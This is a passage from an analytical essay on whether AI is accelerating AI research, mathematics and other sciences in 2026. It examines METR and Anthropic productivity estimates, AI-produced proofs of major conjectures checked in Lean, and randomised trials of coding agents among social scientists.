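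Those years may also have left OpenAI with a backlog of unused research ideas and computing power. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved the problem, it could use the ideas and computing power it already had, and the loss would fall quickly for a while even if AI had contributed nothing. gw doesn't claim that this certainly happened, but thinks anyone who credits AI should first rule it out.

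The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If OpenAI is clearing a backlog, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up the old ideas. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take OpenAI about five or six months at the present pace, compared with about three years at the old pace.

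Measurement problems could also have exaggerated the break. OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions a related concern. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o. The new tokens are longer, which makes them harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the later models look worse than they should compared with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the trend before 2026 looks flatter than it was.

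The best reason not to read 7.1 as a general speed-up is that two broader measures, Epoch AI's index and a second capability index, stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR note of 5 December on this gap. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens when they reason. A model that gains less from thinking for longer could then be much better at predicting text but only slightly ahead on benchmarks.

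### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Code output has grown much faster than capabilities. As described earlier, Kwa converts Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code into about a 2.8-fold gain per researcher, before corrections, and then into about a 1.8-fold speed-up in the company's overall research.

The first step assumed that code and other work can partly replace each other. Kwa found that a different assumption would hardly change the result. The table uses the bottleneck strength θ from Jones's model. It assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and now divide their time as usefully as they can. In each row, code output rises eightfold.

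| Bottleneck strength θ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23 times as fast | 17% | 2.7 |
| 0 | 8 times as fast | 50% | 2.8 |
| ½ | 4.8 times as fast | 83% | 2.9 |

When bottlenecks are strong, extra code adds little by itself, so researchers shift their time to other work. They then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which frees a great deal of time. A smaller speedup is enough when bottlenecks are weak, because researchers shift their time into coding. Stronger bottlenecks therefore imply a larger coding speedup but make extra code less useful, and these two effects nearly cancel out. The strongest possible bottleneck, where code is useful only in fixed proportion to other work, can't explain the eightfold increase, because even instant coding would at most double the amount of code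 worth writing.

The weak point is code quality. A colleague of Kwa's at METR objects that AI may write 1.5 times as much code for the same function and that about half of the new code may have very little value. Useful code would then have risen by a factor of about 2.7 rather than 8. With the same formulas, the gain per researcher drops to 1.6 and the speed-up for the company to 1.3. Kwa replies in part that wordiness can't explain the most recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters.

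Cotra works backwards from METR's measured doubling of progress to how much help researchers must have had. Effective compute grows because companies train with more computing power and find better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the growth and computing power stays on its old path, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments count equally, progress on algorithms rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling it requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra estimates that the doubling required 4 to 9 times as much labour. After several months of faster progress, the remaining ideas are also harder to find, which raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times.

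By Kwa's formula, a company's researchers need to become only 3.5 times as productive to double its progress. The other calculation gives 10, mostly because the two differ in what they treat as a separate input. Both researchers think labour has sped up more than progress, but nobody knows by how much.

### What researchers think, and what trials find

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive, up from 4 times in the March survey. Cotra thinks this agrees surprisingly well with the estimate of 10. However, such reports are not very reliable, which weakens the agreement as evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were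 poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

METR's doubts about surveys come partly from its early 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, chosen at random. The developers thought AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down. The result is out of date as a measure of AI's effect, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but it still shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

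METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, says that these models probably speed developers up substantially, but that the method no longer gives a reliable figure. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to help a lot and did not want to work without it. Suppose AI would cut one task from ten hours to two and another from ten to nine. If a developer submits only the second, the measured gain is about 11%, while the gain across both tasks is about 80%. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much they get done in a day.

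Developers in 2025 overestimated their gains from AI, while the 2026 trial underestimated them. Automatically graded tests overstate how useful AI-written code is. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the standard tests. No controlled experiment yet shows how much AI speeds up research at a leading company.

### How far away are 10 and 40?

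Two of these figures, the eightfold rise in code and the staff's estimate of 12, are close to the threshold of 10, but both describe what researchers do and are weak evidence of how fast AI improves. On Anthropic's capabilities index, the company's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and even the highest of METR's alternative estimates is below 3. At 1.9 times the old pace, the company would need about five years to make the progress that used to take a decade, and 21 years to make the progress that used to take a career.

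The pace of AI research could keep rising. Cotra argues that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, within a year. The arithmetic resembles Solomonoff's calculation for computers that design faster computers, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the pace would rise from 2 to 10 times its starting level in about ten months, and would pass 40 times less than two months later.

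The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the pace rose only 1.4-fold in the first year, as it did when METR included all developers, passing 10 takes a little over two more years. The calculation also assumes that progress caused the whole rise in pace, but METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. METR compares two average slopes, which can't show whether the pace is still rising or jumped once and then held steady. A limited supply of computing power for experiments could stop the acceleration well short of 40, as can happen in the models of the feedback loop.

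### The forecasts

METR's assessment surprised many forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In February, Kwa had published a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research by about 2032. After the assessment, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

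The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", changed its forecasts on 10 November. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors consider it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the doubts about METR's figure and its cause apply to their forecast too.

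The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view from evidence independent of Anthropic's data. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. However, mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, while AI researchers often need a lot of computing power to find out whether an idea works.

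AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. These forecasts make sense if experiments remain a bottleneck, or if AI's gains on well-specified tasks carry over only slowly to the rest of research and the economy.

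These forecasts differ less than their dates do, partly because they concern different events. AI could replace AI researchers years before it automates every other job, so one could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2040. The forecasters disagree mainly about how likely rapid acceleration is in the next two years, and even Erdil's 20% leaves a substantial chance that progress will soon pass the threshold of 10.

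## Did mathematics jump in 2026?

Mathematics has come closer to the thresholds than AI research has. In July 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thought AI probably still lacked much of what good independent research requires, such as long-term planning and consistency (quoted in Willison 2025). That September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help an expert who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (also quoted by Willison). About a year later, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems.

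### January to September

The first results were modest. Lean FRO, the organisation behind the proof-checking language Lean, dates the earliest to January 2026, when people working with AI solved some of the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems that their authors had already solved (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

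In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The critic Gary Marcus called the result clearly impressive but urged scepticism in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*.

Ten more results followed on 1 August. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found all ten solutions using about $2,000 worth of tokens. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, picks out several. One shows that even approximating the closest vector problem is hard. That problem, which matters for cryptography, is to find the point of a many-dimensional grid nearest to a given target. Another result concerns games in which two players share quantum particles but can't communicate, and whether playing many rounds at once makes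 it much harder to win them all. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years on that question in graduate school.

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. It also reports that the model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in the previous 26 years.

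### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by this model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which is normal for research at this level (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

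They report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which disprove a general statement with a single case. Most of the others prove or disprove something more general, so the model did more than search for counterexamples. By their count, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean code. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, puts the share of papers with such code at about 45% in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

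Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says that almost all the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt. According to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, by OpenAI, the average result took as much computing power as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

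### Two of the results

The Unique Games Conjecture was one of the problems in the October release. Subhash Khot proposed it in 2002 to explain why computers often can't find even a nearly optimal answer. A unique game consists of many unknowns, each with k possible values, and many conditions. Each condition links two unknowns so that the value of one determines the value of the other. For example, a condition might require x to be three hours later than y on a clock with k hours.

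If some choice of values meets every condition, a computer can find it easily by trying each value for one unknown and working out the others from it. But if the best choice meets only 99% of the conditions, this method fails, because one wrong value makes the values worked out from it wrong too. Khot conjectured that when k is large enough, it is NP-hard even to distinguish games in which 99% of the conditions can hold together from games in which only 1% can. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

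The conjecture matters because it settles how well computers can do on many practical problems. One is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast algorithm from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. Theorists had proved that guaranteeing more than about 94.1% was NP-hard, but nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could guarantee 90%. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard. Researchers had proved many results of this kind by assuming the conjecture, and the proof confirmed them all at once. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The release also contained a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

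*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and formalised the proof in Lean the next day. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. A ring-shaped ripple travelling inwards on a pond piles up for an instant into a tall spike at the centre. Because the spike passes quickly, the wave should look much smoother on average over a few seconds than it does at that instant.

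To make this exact, mathematicians average the p-th power of the wave's height, which gives tall peaks more weight as p grows. They then ask how smooth the starting wave must be to keep that average under control. Smoothness is counted in derivatives, and fractions of a derivative are allowed. In d dimensions, the requirements are:

smoothness needed at a single moment = (d − 1) × (1/2 − 1/p)

smoothness needed on average over time = slightly more than (d − 1) × (1/2 − 1/p) − 1/p

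The first formula was already a theorem, and the second is Sogge's conjecture for p ≥ 2d/(d − 1). In two dimensions with p = 4, the requirement falls from a quarter of a derivative to almost nothing. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case by 2020, but higher dimensions remained open.

The conjecture implies two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis, in every dimension. One is Stein's restriction conjecture, about waves whose frequencies lie on a curved surface. The other is the Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain needles pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the Kakeya conjecture it must still have the same dimension as the space around it. Mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025, after decades of work.

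### November and December

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes strays from its expected value. OpenAI's October release had contained a weaker bound. It allowed an error of roughly 10¹⁴ in the count of primes up to 10¹⁶, while the Riemann hypothesis allows only about 10⁸.

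On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that answers the invariant subspace problem. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the paper constructs a bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space that maps no closed subspace except the two trivial ones into itself.

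Two days later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes the model's "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

### How many careers is that?

Nobody keeps statistics on how many open problems a mathematician solves in a career, so the comparison relies on a guess. Litt wrote that high-quality research takes months or years. A strong mathematician who took one year per problem and never failed would solve 40 in a 40-year career. A more realistic figure might be 10 to 20, because many attempts fail and mathematicians also teach, write textbooks and develop theories. The table shows how many careers' worth of solutions the October release contained under each assumption.

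| Problems settled in a career | All 234 full solutions | The 156 or so results with Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 careers | 16 careers |
| 20 | 12 careers | 8 careers |
| 40 | 6 careers | 4 careers |

The model did this within six weeks of starting training. At three hours each, the 372 results represent about 1,100 hours of work, or just over half a working year. If the failed attempts took equally long, the total is 12,000 hours, or six working years. Willison (2026) quotes Jake Boggan, who spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a question about closed paths through certain networks, before finding it listed among the solved problems.

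Counting problems ignores how much they differ in importance. Epoch AI sorts its own collection of open problems into tiers by how important mathematicians think they are (*About FrontierMath*). Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the October results worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Many medallists have one or two results of that quality in a career, so by importance the release may represent two or three careers, though these would be careers of the world's best mathematicians.

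All of this compares a workforce of machines with one human career, and by that measure mathematics clearly passed the threshold. The evidence about individuals is thinner. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. For one person to settle the most famous problem in mathematics in months is more than almost anyone achieves in a lifetime, but this is one case, and we don't know how much of the thinking was Alpöge's.

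The speed-up factor for the field depends on how fast mathematicians used to settle problems of similar importance. According to Leech and colleagues, the October proofs cover 90 of the top 500 open problems on a list that AI ranked by importance. If such problems usually stay open for another 50 to 100 years, the field would normally settle 5 to 10 of them a year, and settling 90 would take 9 to 18 years.

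Counting only the very best results gives a lower figure. Navier–Stokes, local smoothing, the three results from October and the three from November and December make about eight. The Fields Medal goes to at most four people every four years, but it excludes anyone over 40, so perhaps one or two results a year reach that level. At that rate, eight results would take four to eight years.

Over 2026 as a whole, progress on well-known problems was perhaps 4 to 18 times as fast as usual, which is around the threshold of 10 and well below 40. But nearly all of that progress came after 1 August. A full year at the pace of those four months would bring about three times as much, which might pass 40 times the usual rate. These estimates count only problems that somebody had already posed, and solving those is just one part of mathematics.

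### Why mathematics?

Pure mathematics needs no laboratory, patients or animals, so nearly all the work is thinking, and a machine that thinks quickly can do most of it. Benjamin Jones's model of bottlenecks predicts a large jump in such a field. With bottlenecks of ordinary strength, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1/S², where S is the share of spending on steps that stay slow. If S is 5%, research can go up to 400 times as fast.

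Checking proofs used to be one of the slow steps in mathematics. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the original Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and experts took about three years to become confident in it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in the field, since no researcher can check every result they rely on. Lean removes much of this bottleneck. Someone writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. People then need to read only the statement of the theorem, which is usually short even when the proof is very long. The statement of OpenAI's October result on the zeta function is nine lines long.

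The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much time this saves. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently raised about such proofs. Readers need to know that the code compiles, that its theorem means the same as the original conjecture, that the code really proves that theorem, and that it doesn't rely on a bug in the kernel. The Lean community answered all four questions within a day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the community's announcement of "full confidence" in the proof.

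Fast, reliable checking also makes it sensible to try many problems at once. A mathematician who spent two years on each problem and succeeded with 9% of them would settle one every 22 years, so people avoid problems they are unlikely to solve. A machine can fail on 91% of its problems and lose only a few hours on each. At three hours an attempt, the October release took about 32 hours of machine work per result, including the failures. Without automatic checking, however, someone would have had to sort the good proofs from a much larger number of bad ones.

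### Did OpenAI pick the right problems?

The success rate depends heavily on which problems the model gets. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, five times the October rate. Many of the 372 problems may have suited the model or received little serious effort before. A strong mathematician who could choose the most suitable of 4,000 problems would also do better than usual. This possibility is a good reason to discount the number of solutions, perhaps by several times. But if a mathematician solves 20 such problems in a career, a tenth of the full solutions would still exceed a career's total.

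Selection for easy problems matters less for the most famous results. Mathematicians had singled out Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture long before AI could attempt them, and many excellent people had tried and failed to solve them.

A related criticism is that these systems answer questions but can't identify which ones are worth asking. In June, The Washington Post (2026) quoted Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, as saying that the models didn't understand why they were working on a problem and had no broader agendas. The models have improved a lot since then, but every famous result of 2026 answered a question that people had posed. A mathematician whose comments appear on Mowshowitz's blog thinks that posing good questions has become more valuable, at least for now, and answering them less valuable.

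The proofs also vary in how much they add besides the answer. Moshkovitz found a new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. People have won major prizes for such work, so this isn't a reason to dismiss the result, but it may do less to open up new areas of mathematics.

### Will the backlog run out?

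A single release can't show whether mathematics has had a lasting increase in its rate of progress or has only worked through a backlog. Mathematicians have been collecting open problems for centuries, and a new method should solve the most accessible ones first. If the same model kept retrying the remaining 3,600 or so problems, it would presumably solve a smaller share each time.

So far the pace has not slowed. OpenAI announced ten results at the start of August, more than 100 by 21 September and 372 by 6 October, and some of the hardest problems were solved after that. If the backlog were running out, the hard problems would remain unsolved. But the models were improving over the same months, so they may have been solving harder problems from the same backlog. If the models stopped improving, the pace might well drop.

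New results also create new problems and tools. Four other papers in the October release cite the result on the zeta function, and another paper built on it within weeks. We would expect this from a growth gain, but it is only one result. A better test would be how quickly AI settles the problems people pose in 2027, once they know what it can do.

### Proofs before understanding

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and that understanding could come long after the proof. Torres reports that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them once at ten pages an hour would take more than twelve years of full-time work. Aaronson expects the proof to stand but thinks it will take years to distil its ideas. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, describes a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean, and places this one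 at the Lean-only end.

If the output of mathematics is human understanding, the slow steps make up a much larger share of research. Suppose that reading, explaining and teaching a result used to account for a third of the cost of research and that people still do all of it. Jones's formula then limits the speed-up factor to 9, however fast machines find proofs. AI may help, since it can explain proofs as well as find them, but people still need time to take in the explanations. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on major AI results, which raises research input at this step and will probably help somewhat.

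A mathematician who wants to apply a theorem often needs only a reliable certificate that it is correct, so some uses don't have to wait. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalization, and anyone can now drop that assumption without reading the proof. The same is true of results that assumed the Unique Games Conjecture.

Outside mathematics the benefits may be small at first. Leech and colleagues see no practical value in the zeta result, because it only provides guarantees for methods that were already fast and reliable enough. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports complaints that outsiders can't use the model that produced the papers. They can check the Lean proofs without it but can't try it on their own problems, so for now OpenAI decides which parts of mathematics it speeds up.

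### Two accounts from physics

Theoretical physics, like mathematics, needs little equipment. In August the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel publicly challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old field. He wanted a problem that was hard because of the amount of calculation, since nobody can tell in advance how hard a new idea is to find, he explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026). Within a month Anthropic told him that Claude had solved one.

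Physicists use scattering amplitudes to predict what happens when particles collide. They calculate them as a series of corrections called loops, and each further loop takes far more work. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, says that a team led by Lance Dixon had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023 for one simplified theory, and that a publicly available Claude model completed the ninth in several days. The model was given a one-sentence prompt, and after that it was only asked for progress reports. It did the calculation by two independent routes, which agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients, and Dixon confirmed the result. The total cost was a few thousand dollars.

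Dixon's team had averaged 2.4 years per loop, so if Claude took five days, it worked about 175 times as fast. But the ninth loop came three years after the eighth, so the record rose no faster than before. Von Hippel, whom Anthropic paid for the article, gives another reason for caution in 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026). The calculation followed a clear recipe that physicists had refined over several papers, and another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. He considers it far easier than a Millennium problem, which reportedly cost OpenAI $15 million. He thinks it mainly shows what a physicist with $1,000 to spare can now do.

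The physicist Matthew Schwartz had more trouble finding questions worth answering. In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic, Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped pushing Claude towards his own problems and let it look for ones that suited it. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in many sciences, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first many of these connections were correct but of little scientific interest, so Schwartz had to work with experts in each field to steer the toolkit towards questions they cared about.

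## Are scientists in other fields getting more done?

Most scientists need data, equipment or other people's cooperation, which mathematicians can largely do without. The best evidence on how much AI helps these scientists comes from a randomised trial in social science. Anthropic gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code, a coding agent that can write and run the analysis for a study with little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), after six months they had started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

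### More projects but no more papers

*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Starting in March 2026, the researchers recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada. They set aside 248 who already used coding agents and randomly divided the other 960 into two groups. One group of 400 received two free months of a subscription that includes Claude Code, worth about $200, and the other 560 received nothing. About 80% of each group answered the final survey. The researchers had registered the outcomes in advance, so they could not pick the most favorable ones afterwards.

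The free access led more people to use AI for data analysis, 42% of the treated group compared with 35% of controls. The gap was slightly wider for cleaning data and for robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under different assumptions. But the number of papers the treated group submitted or posted rose by only 3.5%, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.4% to a rise of 14.5%. An AI grader scored their papers no higher than the control group's. These results are consistent with a modest gain in papers, but not with anything close to a doubling within six months.

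These figures probably understate the effect of using an agent, because not everyone with free access changed their habits and people in the control group could buy access themselves. If only a third of the treated group used an agent because of the offer, that third would account for all the extra projects, so they must have started about 42% more than they otherwise would have. By the same reasoning, the top of the confidence interval corresponds to 44% more papers, still far below the threshold of 10.

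Six months is also short for academic research. A project started in April could hardly have become a finished paper by September. The result on papers therefore mostly tests whether Claude Code sped up work already under way, and the speedup was apparently small at most. The free access ended after two months, and only 31% of the treated group then paid for the subscription, compared with 14% of controls. Regular use of coding agents among the social scientists Anthropic surveyed also rose from 20% in March to 40% in October, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups. A longer trial with continuous access might well find more papers.

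Starting more projects might not lead to more papers if the extra projects get stuck at a later step. 雷峰网's *Anthropic 最新研究：AI 救不起科研？*, a Chinese account of the working paper, reports that 55% of the treated group found their work faster or coding easier, but only 6% said they had gained time to think or write. The researchers also didn't find a clear shift of working hours from coding to reading and writing. People seem to have used the time they saved to code more projects. If a researcher starts four projects a year but has time to write up only three, starting 14% more still leads to three papers. 송 (2026) names getting data, along with writing, as a bottleneck in *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*. A coding agent can do little to speed up an agency that takes months to release its records.

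The trial also shows that comparisons without random assignment can be misleading. The 248 people who already used coding agents posted 27% more papers than the control group, and the AI grader scored their work 0.28 standard deviations higher. People randomly given access posted 3.5% more papers than the control group. Longer experience may explain part of the difference, since the early adopters also used AI to organise material, write and revise. But they may also have been more productive to begin with.

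Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 people conducted before the trial, found a similar pattern. Users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but had submitted no more papers to journals. Use ranged from 39% of economists to 4% of education researchers. People at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents, so comparing users with non-users partly means comparing well-funded researchers with the rest.

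### Three studies by AI companies

Between September and November 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists use AI. All three studies combine usage records with a survey, but their main figures measure different things.

| Company | Records of use | Scientists surveyed | Main figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 million interactions with Gemini, filtered for science | 637 | nearly 7 hours saved a week | scientists' own estimates |
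| OpenAI | over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 | 1.9 times as efficient | scientists' own estimates |
| Anthropic | 207,049 research sessions with Claude | 528 | output up about 2-fold now and up to 16-fold later, in computational fields | an economic model |

In Google's study, *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report that scientists put most of the seven hours they save back into research. Someone who can do 40 hours' work in 33 hours can do 21% more in a 40-hour week. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, according to Codreanu, 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. If the seven hours don't already exclude checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it can do only 15% more.

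OpenAI's respondents thought AI made them about 1.9 times as efficient at the same quality of work, according to 凤凰网's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Taken literally, that would save 19 hours of a 40-hour week, nearly three times as much as in Google's survey. But they may have been thinking only of the tasks they use AI for. They were also probably keener on AI than most scientists, because they had joined a pilot programme that gave academics free access to ChatGPT.

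There is better evidence on how the scientists used ChatGPT than on how much it helped them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) used automatic classifiers to sort their messages by research activity. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists followed up on about a third of requests to ask for a clarification, a check or a revision, so they still spent time on tasks they had delegated. They followed up more often when the request required more expertise.

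The survey's most optimistic finding is that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the question asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers are forecasts, and the 98% includes anyone who expects the discovery sooner, whether in nine years or in one. The result is therefore compatible with a speed-up factor of about 1.1.

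Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers sessions from August and September. One of its three lead authors is Benjamin Jones, the economist behind the model of bottlenecks. An AI classifier matched each session to a list of 7,262 research tasks. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that data analysis made up 34% of conversations with Claude and 48% of sessions in Claude Code. Surveyed researchers considered generating ideas and collecting data most important, but scientists used Claude relatively little for either.

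The study also had an AI judge how well current models could in theory do each task. For the fifth of tasks it rated highest, scientists used Claude two to four times as much as the time those tasks take would suggest. They hardly used it for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarizes the pattern as heavy use where the model already performs well and little use on the problems scientists call hardest. If those problems are the bottlenecks, even heavy use could have a small effect on how fast a field advances.

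Nobody has observed the two-fold or 16-fold gains, which are modelled estimates. The two-fold estimate assumes that scientists hand over everything current AI models could do. According to 凤凰网's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), AI would then take over between 27% and 52% of researchers' hours on a new study, with a median of 38%, and output would rise 2.02-fold in statistics and 1.96-fold in computer science. Simple arithmetic gives similar numbers, since using the freed hours for more research would raise output by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.52), or 2.1, at 52% and by 1.6 at the median of 38%.

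The larger figure assumes that AI does every step that isn't physical, which would raise output in these two fields by up to 15 or 16 times. That would pass the threshold of 10 but not the threshold of 40. The researchers present both figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that laboratory work keeps the gains lower in biology and chemistry.

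All three companies sell the tools they studied, and all three samples lean towards people who like using them. Google recruited its scientists through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Anthropic took its sessions from personal subscriptions. This is a reason to treat the estimates of time saved as upper limits for the average scientist in 2026. Anthropic also ran the social-science trial, but random assignment protects that trial against much of the bias. The company also had little reason to seek a result of no extra papers.

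### More papers per scientist

Researchers can check what scientists say about themselves against published papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million papers posted online between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions, which let them recognise later abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They treated an author as having adopted language models from the first such paper, then compared adopters with similar authors who had not adopted them.

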